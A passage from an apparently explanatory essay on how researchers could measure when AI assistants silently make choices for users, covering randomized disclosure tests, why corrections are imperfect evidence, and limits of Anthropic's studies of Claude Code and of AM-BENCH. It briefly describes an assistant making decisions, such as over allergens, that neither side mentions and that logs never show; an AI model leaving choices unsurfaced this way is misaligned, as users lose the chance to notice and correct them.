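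A developer can learn more by having the assistant add a line such as "I've made it blue" in a randomly chosen half of sessions. If users correct the colour more often in those sessions, some of the earlier silence came from people who hadn't noticed it. If they don't, indifference becomes more likely, though people may have skipped the line. To separate indifference from delegation, the developer could compare reactions to colours the assistant chose carefully with reactions to ordinary colours chosen at random. Indifferent users should accept both equally often, while users who delegated the choice should object to more of the random ones, as long as they look.

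Corrections are better evidence than silence, but they don't always reveal a preference the user already had. The volunteer may have had no view about the drawing until they saw a cartoon cake in a draft. They may also have changed their mind or learned that the committee wanted something else. In each case, a question at the start wouldn't have prevented the correction.

Another limit of Anthropic's studies is that Claude made the classifications. It had to judge from each conversation why someone stopped or who made a decision. If it overlooks the same kinds of detail when classifying conversations as when helping users, it will miss some of the silent choices that matter most. Decisions that neither side mentions are particularly hard to count. If neither the volunteer nor the assistant thinks of allergens, the transcript contains no decision about them, and the log shows no mistake by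 the assistant.

The figures also come from one company's product, used mainly for programming. Programmers often discover a bad choice when a test fails, but a volunteer making a flyer has no such test, so a wrong choice could go unnoticed for longer. Product design also matters, since in *AM-BENCH* the same models asked almost three times as often in one harness as in the others. Anthropic's percentages describe Claude Code and its users in early 2026, and other assistants may divide the decisions differently.
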